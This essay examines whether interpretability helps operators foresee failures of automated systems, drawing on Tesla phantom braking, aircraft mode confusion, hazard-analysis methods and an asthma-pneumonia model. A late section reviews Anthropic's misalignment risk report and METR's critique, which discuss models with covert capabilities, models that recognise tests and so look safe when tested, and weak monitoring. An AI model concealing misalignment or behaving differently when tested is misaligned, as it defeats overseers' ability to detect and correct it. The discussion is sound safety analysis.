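# Interpretability and operators' ability to anticipate failures of automated systems

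## Operators, failure modes and opaque models

Automated systems fly aircraft, run chemical plants and drive cars, usually with a person nearby who can step in. An operator is anyone who runs, supervises or can override such a system. Operators have to foresee, at least roughly, how the system will fail. This is harder with many newer systems because they use neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training to fit data. Nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from those numbers. Interpretability researchers try to make such models understandable to people. Whether that understanding helps anyone anticipate a failure is a separate question, which psychologists and safety engineers were studying in other machines long before neural networks became common.

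### A car that brakes for no visible reason

In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation covering about 695,000 Tesla cars after receiving 314 complaints of sudden braking on an empty road, which drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case in June 2026, counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla. Typically, a car was travelling at highway speed with cruise control or another driver-assistance feature engaged when it lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers described sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the agency identified no collisions.

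Tesla issued two firmware updates in early 2022 to address the slowdowns, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. These counts are a rough guide to frequency, since complaints also rose when the problem was in the news. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists. The public record does not establish the cause. Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but this does not show what in the software produced the braking.

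A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can go wrong, with its own trigger and effect. Phantom braking is one, and failing to brake for a stopped lorry is another that the same car might have. The driver would need to press the accelerator in the first case and the brake in the second. What counts as failure depends on somebody's expectation. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, says failure usually means performance below a widely accepted standard or expectation, but asks who sets the expectation and whether "the system" includes the people and the organisation around the machine. Components can each work to exacting standards and still fail in combination. Chiou's example is a hospital ward where several health monitors together produce alarm fatigue and medical errors.

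### From control rooms to learned models

Concern about the operator's position goes back at least to the process plants of the 1970s and 1980s. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, mostly watching the machine and taking over when something unusual happens. Both duties are hard for someone who no longer controls the process by hand. Manual skill decays without use, and so does knowledge gained by acting and seeing the result. Even a motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control.

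Bainbridge argued that an operator cannot verify in real time that a computer is following its rules, because the computer decides faster and weighs more variables. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no good basis for that judgement either. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Where a person must monitor the details, Bainbridge wanted the computer to decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that made it less efficient. This is close to the modern argument for interpretable models, including the trade-off. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, Strauch considered the problems still unresolved after more than three decades of research and accident investigations.

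Detailed evidence soon came from airliners. A flight management system can fly most of a route by itself. It operates in one of several modes, which are settings with different rules for controlling speed, height and heading, and it sometimes changes mode without a command from the crew. Mode confusion occurs when the crew is wrong about which mode is active or what that mode will do. The NASA work *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* counted four then-recent airline accidents involving mode problems.

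Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected descriptions of such surprises from 135 Boeing 737-300 pilots. The largest group concerned automatic vertical navigation. Pilots could not picture the path that the computer was calculating, so they could not anticipate what the aircraft would do to follow it. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Only 135 of the 887 pilots who received the questionnaire answered, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of surprise that occur than to their frequency. Sarter and Woods attributed the surprises partly to displays that did not show clearly what the automation was doing, and partly to "buggy mental models". A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why, which they use to predict what it will do next.

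The logic of the flight computer was hard to follow from the pilot's seat, but engineers had written it and could look it up. With machine learning, engineers do not write the logic themselves, so they cannot look it up in the same way. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, compare three cases. A simplified autopilot follows rules such as "if the nose drops, lift it", and an investigator can work out afterwards which rule fired. A linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling has one number for each, so anyone can see which counts for more. A deep neural network has far more numbers, and each connects to many others instead of to one recognisable factor. Rudner and Toner therefore consider the term "black box" slightly wrong, because people can see the numbers and understand the arithmetic but cannot connect the numbers to anything they care about, such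 as why a model mistook a cat for a dog. A system is opaque in this sense when people cannot tell from its internals why it produces its outputs.

Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, because people build them for a purpose and make identifiable choices and assumptions along the way. Much of this is right. An investigator can find out which sensors a car has, when the manufacturer changed them and what the software is for, as NHTSA did. But a driver can't learn from these facts why the car braked at a particular shadow.

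### Explanations and whether they are faithful

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model computes its outputs. The word also refers to methods for improving that understanding. An explanation is any account of the model's behaviour that a person receives. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish an explanation from an interpretation, which is the understanding someone gains from the explanation. The distinction matters because an accurate explanation can fail to improve a person's understanding.

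Interpretability methods fall into four kinds. Some models are readable by design, like the linear salary model or a network that passes its reasoning through a layer of human concepts. Other methods explain a model afterwards without changing it, for instance with a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. Researchers can also read a network's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, groups these readings with the after-the-fact methods because both rely on approximations. A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, and a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into simpler features, reproduces them with some error. Researchers can partly solve this by changing an internal component and measuring the effect on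 the output. Finally, a language model can write an explanation of its own answer. This requires only access to inputs and outputs (black-box access), whereas reading activations requires access to the model's internals (white-box access). *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that a language model may simply imitate the explanations people give.

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what caused the output. If the car's screen displays "vehicle ahead" when a shadow triggered the braking, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Researchers have defined faithfulness more precisely in several ways that are not equivalent. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the model's mechanism.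 One requirement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is agreement, which means that the importance an explanation assigns to each factor must predict, within a set tolerance, what happens when someone changes that factor. For example, if the explanation attributes the braking to the shadow, editing the shadow out of the camera image should stop the braking.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) treats an explanation as faithful to the extent that someone who has read it gets better at predicting the model's answers to similar inputs. This definition is the closest to what an operator needs, and it leads to simulatability, the accuracy with which people can predict a model's outputs. It is also less strict about mechanism, since an explanation could support good predictions on related inputs while getting the model's internal steps wrong. No usable explanation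 is complete, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) points out that one with perfect fidelity and completeness would be the original model itself.

### The engineer, the analyst and the operator

An engineer can change the model. At Tesla, this meant rewriting parts of the software and sending out new firmware. A useful explanation for this work is detailed enough to locate the fault in a component, a sensor or a set of training examples. The engineer can spend weeks on the problem and test guesses by making changes.

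The analyst, who may be a regulator, an auditor or a safety assessor inside the company, must approve or refuse the system but usually cannot alter the model. Analysts need to know under what conditions it fails, how often and with what consequences, and they need evidence that will withstand a challenge. NHTSA's investigators twice sent Tesla formal requests for data, and eventually based their decision on the size of the hazard, without an established mechanism for the failures.

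The driver had between one and three seconds, which is too little time to use a saliency map. It helps to know beforehand that the car sometimes brakes when nothing is in the way and that pressing the accelerator overrides the braking. A display that shows what the car is responding to may also help.

Tomsett and colleagues draw finer distinctions, with six roles that include the people affected by a decision and those whose data trained the model. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) identifies four audiences, including the human operator, from a review of legal requirements. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), the formality and accountability that regulators and auditors want may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. In practice, explanations mainly served engineers, at least in the early years. The interviews in *Explainable Machine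 Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that machine-learning engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of individual outputs, which helped them audit models before release. An explanation's success in that setting is weak evidence that it would help a driver.

### Predictability and understandability

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of military AI for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) writes that AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. A system can meet one of these demands without meeting the other.

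Someone who drives the same road every day may learn that the car brakes under a particular bridge around noon. That driver can predict the failure and be ready to accelerate without knowing the cause. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* bases a research programme on this possibility. It argues that when a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than whether anyone can explain it afterwards. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each succeed in 62.5% of conditions. One fails mainly on winding roads, so a simple formula with a single variable predicts its failures well. Another fails mainly in fog. The last two may have no usable pattern of failure. A buyer should prefer the predictable systems, and can identify them without examining the inside of any model. However, such forecasts depend on past results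 in comparable conditions. A software update or an unfamiliar road can make the driver's rule useless without warning, and knowing the cause ought to help most in those cases.

Operators also fail to anticipate the behavior of systems whose rules were all written by people. In one incident collected by Sarter and Woods, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but left the old cruise altitude in the flight computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have begun descending, it stayed level and its airspeed dropped from 280 to 190 knots. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain its calculated path. The pilots eventually worked out the reason. Even someone who knows what each setting does can fail to foresee the effect of an unchanged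 entry during a busy approach.

Feeling able to predict a system is different from being able to predict it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict the outputs of a program that classifies the sentiment of text, and to say how predictable they found it. Adding explanations changed how predictable the program seemed but not how often people predicted it correctly. Adding randomness made their predictions worse without making the program seem less predictable. People who found the program more predictable did tend to predict it better, and the task involved none of the pressure of flying a plane or driving a car. Even so, an operator's confidence after reading an explanation is weak evidence that the explanation improved their predictions.

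UNIDIR later quoted Holland Michel as calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for phantom braking. After a few hundred complaints, any driver who had heard of them could expect the car to brake for no reason at some point, but could not predict exactly when.

### From internals to action

Interpretability can prevent harm only if an explanation captures something about the model's internals, the explanation improves a person's mental model, the mental model leads to a correct prediction, and the prediction changes what the person does. Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

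A system's explanation may misreport its internals, as with the "vehicle ahead" message, or the system may be unable to provide one. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) address the second problem in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Because opaque driving software makes it hard for drivers to anticipate when it will fail, they add a layer of human concepts to the software and test the result on a real car.

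A faithful explanation may not improve an operator's mental model, and may make it worse. A driver who learns that a shadow caused one episode may conclude that the car is safe on cloudy days, which does not follow. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, treats predictability as essential to coordination between people and machines. It suggests asking people to predict the machine's conclusions to find out what mental model they have formed.

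Operators may know how a system works and still fail to predict what it will do when they need to. Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots abort a take-off in a simulator. 65% of the pilots did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust, and so did not disconnect it. Yet 15% of these pilots could describe the active settings correctly in the debriefing. Sarter and Woods call knowledge inert if people can recite it but do not apply it when it matters. Only four of the twenty pilots handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four was following the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

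An operator who anticipates a problem still needs to know how to respond effectively. In the same simulator, the pilots had to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of the several ways to do this, and fourteen also believed they could use at least one inappropriate method, which could have delayed them.

Engineers face a similar gap. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) define an action as a decision that people would not have taken without the insight, and argue that much interpretability research never leads to one. A finding that layers 7 and 9 of a network "interact together" gives a developer little to act on. They also cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering a language model. The same comparison applies to operators. The drivers in the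 Tesla complaints typically pressed the accelerator without any explanation of the braking, so an explanation has to help people do better than they already do without one.

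## What opacity does to hazard analysis before deployment

Drivers discovered phantom braking on the road. Safety analysts try to find such failures earlier through hazard analysis, a structured procedure for listing how a system could cause harm. Engineers developed the main procedures for machines whose parts people had designed and could describe. All of these procedures require the analyst to write down a cause, but with a neural network the cause is often unknown. How much this matters depends on the method and on what testing can provide instead.

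A car might have a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained to locate people in camera images. Separate software uses the detector's output to determine when to brake, and a driver can override the software.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) divides a system into components and examines them one by one. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and in US nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe seven steps, which for the detector would go roughly like this:

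1. List what the component must do. The detector must report every person in the car's path early enough for the car to stop.
2. List the ways in which each function can go wrong. The detector may miss a person, report one too late, or report one who is not there.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur, from 1 to 10.
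5. Identify the controls that could reveal the failure, such as tests and monitors, and score detection from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores. The result is the risk priority number.
7. Choose remedies, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

An analyst can list functions, failures and effects from a specification and some knowledge of traffic, but has to understand the component to name a cause. If a camera cable fails, the analyst can write "corroded connector" and look up how often connectors corrode. If the detector misses someone, writing "the network did not recognise the person" only restates the failure. Not knowing the causes also affects the list of failures, because each failure mode has its own trigger. Failing to detect people in wheelchairs and failing to detect people at dusk may be separate failures with different remedies, but an analyst who does not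 know the triggers will enter them as one.

Of the three ratings, opacity undermines detection the most. On the usual scale, a detection score of 1 means that the controls will almost certainly catch the failure, and 10 means that they almost certainly will not. (Rismani and colleagues print the scale in reverse, which would give easily caught failures the higher priority.) Suppose, for illustration, that a team gives the missed pedestrian a severity of 9, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 4. The risk priority number is then 9 × 3 × 4 = 108.

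The detection score of 4 is hard to defend. A broken cable produces an error signal that a monitor can catch, but a detector that misses a pedestrian produces no report, just as it would on an empty road. Tests before release will reveal the weakness only if they happen to include the kind of person or scene that the detector misses, and nobody can identify that kind by inspecting the network. One engineer might reasonably score detection at 4 and another at 9. The risk priority number then ranges from 108 to 243, rising by 27 with each point. If the team has decided to act on anything above 150, it will act on this failure at a detection score of 6 but not at 5.

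The risk priority number can mislead even when everyone understands the component, because it multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection as if they were quantities like length or weight. The three scales are ordinal, so they rank things without fixing the distances between them. A failure with an occurrence score of 6 happens more often than one with a score of 5, but it could be twice as often or ten times as often. A risk priority number of 243 therefore does not mean 2.25 times as much risk as 108.

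The ranking can reverse when nothing about the failures has changed. Suppose the team scores phantom braking at 5 on each scale, giving it 125 and placing it above the missed pedestrian at 108. Another team might divide the lower severities into fewer categories and so label the same harm 4. Phantom braking then scores 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 and falls below the missed pedestrian, although both teams agree about how bad each event is and how often it happens. Very different failures can also share a number, since the thousand possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products. A minor fault (severity 4) that occurs constantly could also score 108. The car industry's 2019 FMEA handbook replaced the multiplication with look-up tables that put severity first.

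This makes the risk priority number at best a rough way to rank failure modes. For an opaque component, the reasons for the detection score are more useful than the overall number because they show which tests are missing.

### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from one unwanted event, called the top event, and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must happen. The analyst continues until each branch ends in a basic event, which has a known failure rate or doesn't need to be divided further.

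For the car, the top event might be hitting a person who steps into the road. Either the brakes fail, or the detector misses the person and the driver does not brake in time. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that for each such encounter the brakes fail one time in a million, the detector misses the person one time in a thousand, and the driver fails to react one time in ten. The analyst multiplies across the AND gate and adds across the OR gate:

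0.001 × 0.1 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0001, or about one collision in 10,000 encounters.

Opacity first affects a fault tree at its lowest level. An engineer can divide "the brakes fail" into a leak, a worn pad and a faulty pump, and inspect each, but can't divide "the detector misses the person" in the same way. The analyst can still complete the calculation by entering a measured miss rate, without knowing what causes the misses.

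The AND gate causes more trouble, because the multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent. Suppose every miss happens in low sun, which also dazzles the driver, who then fails to react half the time. The result becomes 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, five times as high, though the detector's miss rate has not changed. To see the connection, an analyst would need to know that glare causes the misses, not just how often they happen.

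Opacity also makes it hard to tell how much safety a backup adds. Two detectors that each miss one person in a thousand would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent. But if engineers trained both networks on the same images, the networks may miss the same people, in which case the second adds almost nothing. The wiring diagram shows two separate components either way. To find out whether the networks share a weakness, engineers have to test them together under many conditions or compare what each has learned.

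### What a clean test record supports

Testing can show roughly how often a component fails even when nobody can explain why. Suppose the component fails with probability *p* on each independent trial. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If no failures occur in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability equals 5%. If the failure rate were any higher, this result would have a probability below 5%.

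The bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is therefore about 0.001. An analyst can enter this figure for the detector in the fault tree, or use it to choose the occurrence score in an FMEA, without knowing anything about the network. However, supporting a rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 0.0016 after 3,000 trials.

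The bound holds only if each trial is a random draw from the conditions in which the system will operate. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 trials took place at dusk. For dusk alone, the bound is about 3/30, or one failure in ten. If the manufacturer sells the same car where a fifth of encounters happen at dusk, the clean record is compatible with an overall failure rate of about 0.02, twenty times the original bound.

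Test trials may also not be independent. Three thousand video frames of one person crossing a street are closer to one trial than to 3,000. A software update also produces a different model, so strictly the count of trials starts again unless someone can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

In each of these cases, knowing the causes would make the tests more useful. If engineers learned that the detector relied on seeing legs, they would know to test it on people in long coats or behind parked cars, instead of waiting for such scenes to appear at random. They might also be able to argue that the time of day makes no difference. Without that knowledge, they have to guess which conditions matter, and the bound does not reflect how good the guess is.

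### Hazards in the control structure

Analysts use FMEA and fault trees mainly to find things that break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that accidents can also happen when every part works as designed, because somebody or something gives the wrong command at the wrong time. Analysts have used STPA in aviation, defence and nuclear power. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) divides it into five steps.

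The analyst first names the accidents to prevent, such as injury to a pedestrian, and then draws a diagram of the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, to what, and what feedback comes back. In the car, the braking software commands the brakes and receives reports from the detector, the driver can override the software, and the manufacturer can update it. The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe: it is not given when needed, it is given when it does harm, it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. Next, the analyst writes causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could arise, and finally turns these scenarios into safety requirements.

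The analyst needs to know about the model's internals once the analysis reaches the causal scenarios. Until then, the analyst treats the detector as a box that sends reports, which is why advocates of the method sometimes claim that control-structure analysis doesn't require looking inside the model. The braking command is a fair test of this claim, and the entries below are illustrative.

| Unsafe command | Requirement an analyst can write without knowing the cause | What stays blank |
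|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake for a person | A separate sensor can also trigger braking | Which people the detector misses, and why |
| The car brakes on an empty road | The driver can override the braking at once | What in the image the network takes for an obstacle |
| The car brakes too late | The car slows down when visibility is poor | Why the network recognises some people only at close range |
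| The car stops braking too soon | The software holds the brakes until the path has been clear for a set time | Why the network loses a person it had already found |

The requirements are useful. An analyst could have listed "brakes on an empty road" as a hazard before Tesla sold any cars with the fault, and that hazard directly implies the need for the override that drivers later relied on.

The analysis would not have identified which scenes Tesla should photograph or which part of the software it should change. It also would not have given a frequency, because STPA deliberately leaves out likelihood. Some requirements are also weaker than they look. For example, a separate sensor helps only if it does not fail in the same conditions as the camera, so the independence problem applies here too.

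The step that identifies unsafe commands has a subtler gap. Qi and colleagues cite the method's handbook for the view that its four categories of unsafe command are complete. That claim holds for the kinds of hazard but only partly for the circumstances in which they arise, because a command is unsafe only in some contexts and nothing guarantees that the analyst will list them all. For example, braking is right when a person is ahead but wrong when there is only a shadow, and the analyst has to think of the shadow to include that case. The conditions written in conventional software suggest which contexts to consider, but for a learned detector the analyst relies on experience, test results and imagination.

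### Extending the analysis into the making of the model

Several groups have tried to fill in the blank column. Qi and colleagues searched for papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components and narrowed 144 results to 31. Self-driving cars were the most common subject. All 31 papers modelled the system in operation, but only two also modelled its development, and none divided a component into smaller parts. Qi and colleagues argue that this is usually enough for ordinary components, because engineers have a specification to consult. But a learned component may fail because of its data, its training or the design of its network, and watching the failure on the road may never reveal the cause.

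Their extension, DeepSTPA, keeps the five steps and adds detail to the diagram. It now shows each stage of the model's lifecycle, from preparing the data or simulated environment to training, evaluation and release. People give commands at each stage, and any of these commands can be unsafe. The diagram also divides the network into its layers, each of which passes signals to the next.

Qi and colleagues applied DeepSTPA to an automatic emergency brake that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error, guided by a reward function that scores the outcomes of its actions. Ordinary STPA readily identifies the failure to send the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA added mistakes that developers could make months earlier, such as writing a reward function that leaves out a secondary goal, or choosing the wrong training settings. At the level of layers,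 it added that an early layer might scan the image in steps so large that it loses detail, and that the network might estimate the value of its best action incorrectly.

The half of the method that covers development seems stronger. A reviewer can read an incomplete reward function and correct it without understanding the trained network. Analysts can include the people who choose the data in the control structure, just as they include the driver.

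The layer entries come from general knowledge of how networks of this type go wrong, not from examining what this particular network learned, so an analyst can write them for almost any such network. "The layer loses detail" is a hypothesis, and someone still has to test whether it happens here and which pedestrians it affects. The remedies are similarly general: more varied training data, a better balance between trying new actions and using known ones, and additional reward signals. DeepSTPA gives an investigator useful places to look, but it does not make the network less opaque.

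The evidence that DeepSTPA works better than ordinary STPA is also thin. Qi and colleagues rated their own method as finding hazards and causes "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA as finding them "partially". They did not count how many real failures each would have caught, and a larger diagram naturally produces more entries. They also rated DeepSTPA's time, cost and difficulty as high and ordinary STPA's as low.

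Analysts can also use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an older method from the chemical industry. A team takes each point in a plant and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to the flow, pressure or temperature there. For "no flow" at a pump, the team considers what could stop the flow and what would happen next. The team needs to know how the system works internally to find causes, but the guide words help people imagine deviations they had not thought of. Researchers have developed HAZOP-like methods for learning-enabled systems, including a hierarchical one that Qi and colleagues cite.

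A team applying "less" to the detector's training images might notice that few were taken at night, and applying "other than" might lead it to check for mislabelled people. DeepSTPA partly follows this style by dividing unsafe commands into "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed". Such prompts work well on data and on decisions that people made. They are harder to apply to the signals inside a trained network, because a team needs to know what a signal should be before it can say there is too much of it.

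It is unclear whether developers would use any of these methods. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who dealt with social and ethical risks at six companies. The practitioners' first impressions were that FMEA and STPA could add useful structure but would be difficult to fit into a fast-moving industry. Martelaro and colleagues, who had earlier interviewed eight practitioners, were more pessimistic and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning.

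### Hazard analysis for general-purpose models

A pedestrian detector has a single function, but the most capable general-purpose systems, often called frontier AI, can write software, search the web and carry out long tasks, so an analyst cannot begin with a complete list of their functions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the companies building these systems mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks, but do not describe a systematic method for identifying hazards.

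Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for an AI agent working inside the company that developed it. The analysis identified technical, human, organisational and operational causes of hazards that an unstructured discussion could miss. It could identify them without considering the model's inner mechanisms because many lay in how the people and software around the model interact.

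This is a demonstration by one analyst on one scenario. The original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so it is unsurprising that the analysis found more causes, and Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might produce similar results. There is some evidence that STPA can be worth the effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used it to study the reliability of a service. They judged that the defects they found would probably have shown how to prevent at least four major incidents. They made that judgement in hindsight, and the service was not a frontier model.

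The system-level approach assumes that an analyst can treat the model as untrustworthy and still keep the whole system safe. The reasons for the model's behaviour matter less when that is possible. But if safety depends on the model behaving well, the analyst has to find out what the model is disposed to do, and cannot learn this from a diagram of the company.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

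Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to address this question in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the previous report had rated this risk "very low".

Anthropic built the argument from eight claims. One is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice, and a third is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known or narrower problems. The evidence for the claim about unnoticed misalignment includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which the company deliberately trained models badly, a review of the actual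 training, and an assessment of the finished models.

A fault tree of much of this argument would have an AND gate near the top, because a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, capable of serious harm and able to get past the safeguards. As with the car's detector and driver, the gate offers less protection if one factor affects several branches, and growing capability might be such a factor. A more capable model could do more damage and might also be better at recognising a test, in which case its good behaviour during testing would be weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The 3/*n* bound has the same limitation, since a trial that the model recognises as a trial is not a sample of ordinary use. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment, and adds that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant traits could change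 suddenly as models grow.

The evaluation group METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

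In FMEA terms, METR accepted a low overall risk rating while giving detection a poor score. The two judgements are compatible because a model that cannot do much harm does not need a reliable detector of bad intentions. But the conclusion is temporary, because developers are working to increase capabilities. If the methods cannot detect a higher risk, a future "low" rating from the same methods would be hard to distinguish from a mistake.

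Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's agreement is therefore not an independent measurement of the risk. Its criticism of the methods can be credible with less access, because a reader can find an argument inadequate without being able to establish the true answer.

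A few weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued that the field has no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that companies' claims about this risk are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can check the judgement calls. This would help hazard analysts even if the models stayed opaque, because outsiders could see which conditions the tests covered, and which entries in the analysis rest on measurement and which on opinion.

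## Whether hidden logic makes unwanted behaviour more likely

Hazard analysis of an opaque model gives wide ranges for some risks and no estimate for others. Whether opaque models also fail more often is a separate question. Two pedestrian detectors could give the same output for every possible image, even if one is a neural network that nobody can read and the other is a set of readable rules. An analyst could estimate the risk of the readable detector much more precisely, but both would miss the same people, so cars fitted with them would fail to brake equally often.

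If an opaque system and an interpretable one produce the same outputs, opacity can change the number of accidents only by changing what people do. Engineers may leave more defects unfixed before release, or operators may catch fewer failures in use.

### A harm rate in three parts

These effects fit into one formula:

harm rate = trigger rate × (1 − share of defects fixed before release) × (1 − share of failures caught in use)

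The trigger rate is how often the system, as first built, would fail per use. Each defect counts towards the share fixed in proportion to how often it triggers, because fixing nine rare defects prevents few failures if the tenth defect causes most of them. The share caught is the proportion of failures that an operator or a separate safeguard stops before they do harm.

The figures below are illustrative and assume a trigger rate of 0.001.

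| Case | Defects fixed before release | Failures caught in use | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque system | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00025 |
| Transparency helps engineers a lot | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.00012 |
| Transparency helps engineers a little | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.00036 |

Transparency roughly halves the harm in the second row and raises it by 44% in the third. The share caught falls in both rows because operators may relax when they feel they understand a system. Some experiments have also found that seeing a model's workings makes people worse at correcting its mistakes.

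With 55% of defects fixed, transparency reduces harm only if operators still catch more than about 44% of failures. Fixing 80% keeps the harm rate at or below 0.0002, so transparency then reduces harm even if operators catch no failures.

The two shares can also be linked. If engineers fix the obvious defects, the remaining failures may be harder to notice, and operators will then catch a smaller share even if they are as alert as before.

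### Asthma and pneumonia

A medical project from the mid-1990s shows how a readable model can expose a defect before release. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and revisits its data. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

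Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a weight. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. On a second dataset, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

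The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where effective treatment lowered their risk below that of other pneumonia patients. Without that treatment, their risk was much higher. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might therefore have sent asthmatic patients home when they needed intensive care.

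Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. The test records contained the same pattern as the training records, so a model that learned the pattern would score better.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk. They knew of several possible repairs, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same association between asthma and lower risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

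Opacity did not harm any patients here, since it kept the networks out of use. It may still have had a downside, because the project gave up the more accurate model.

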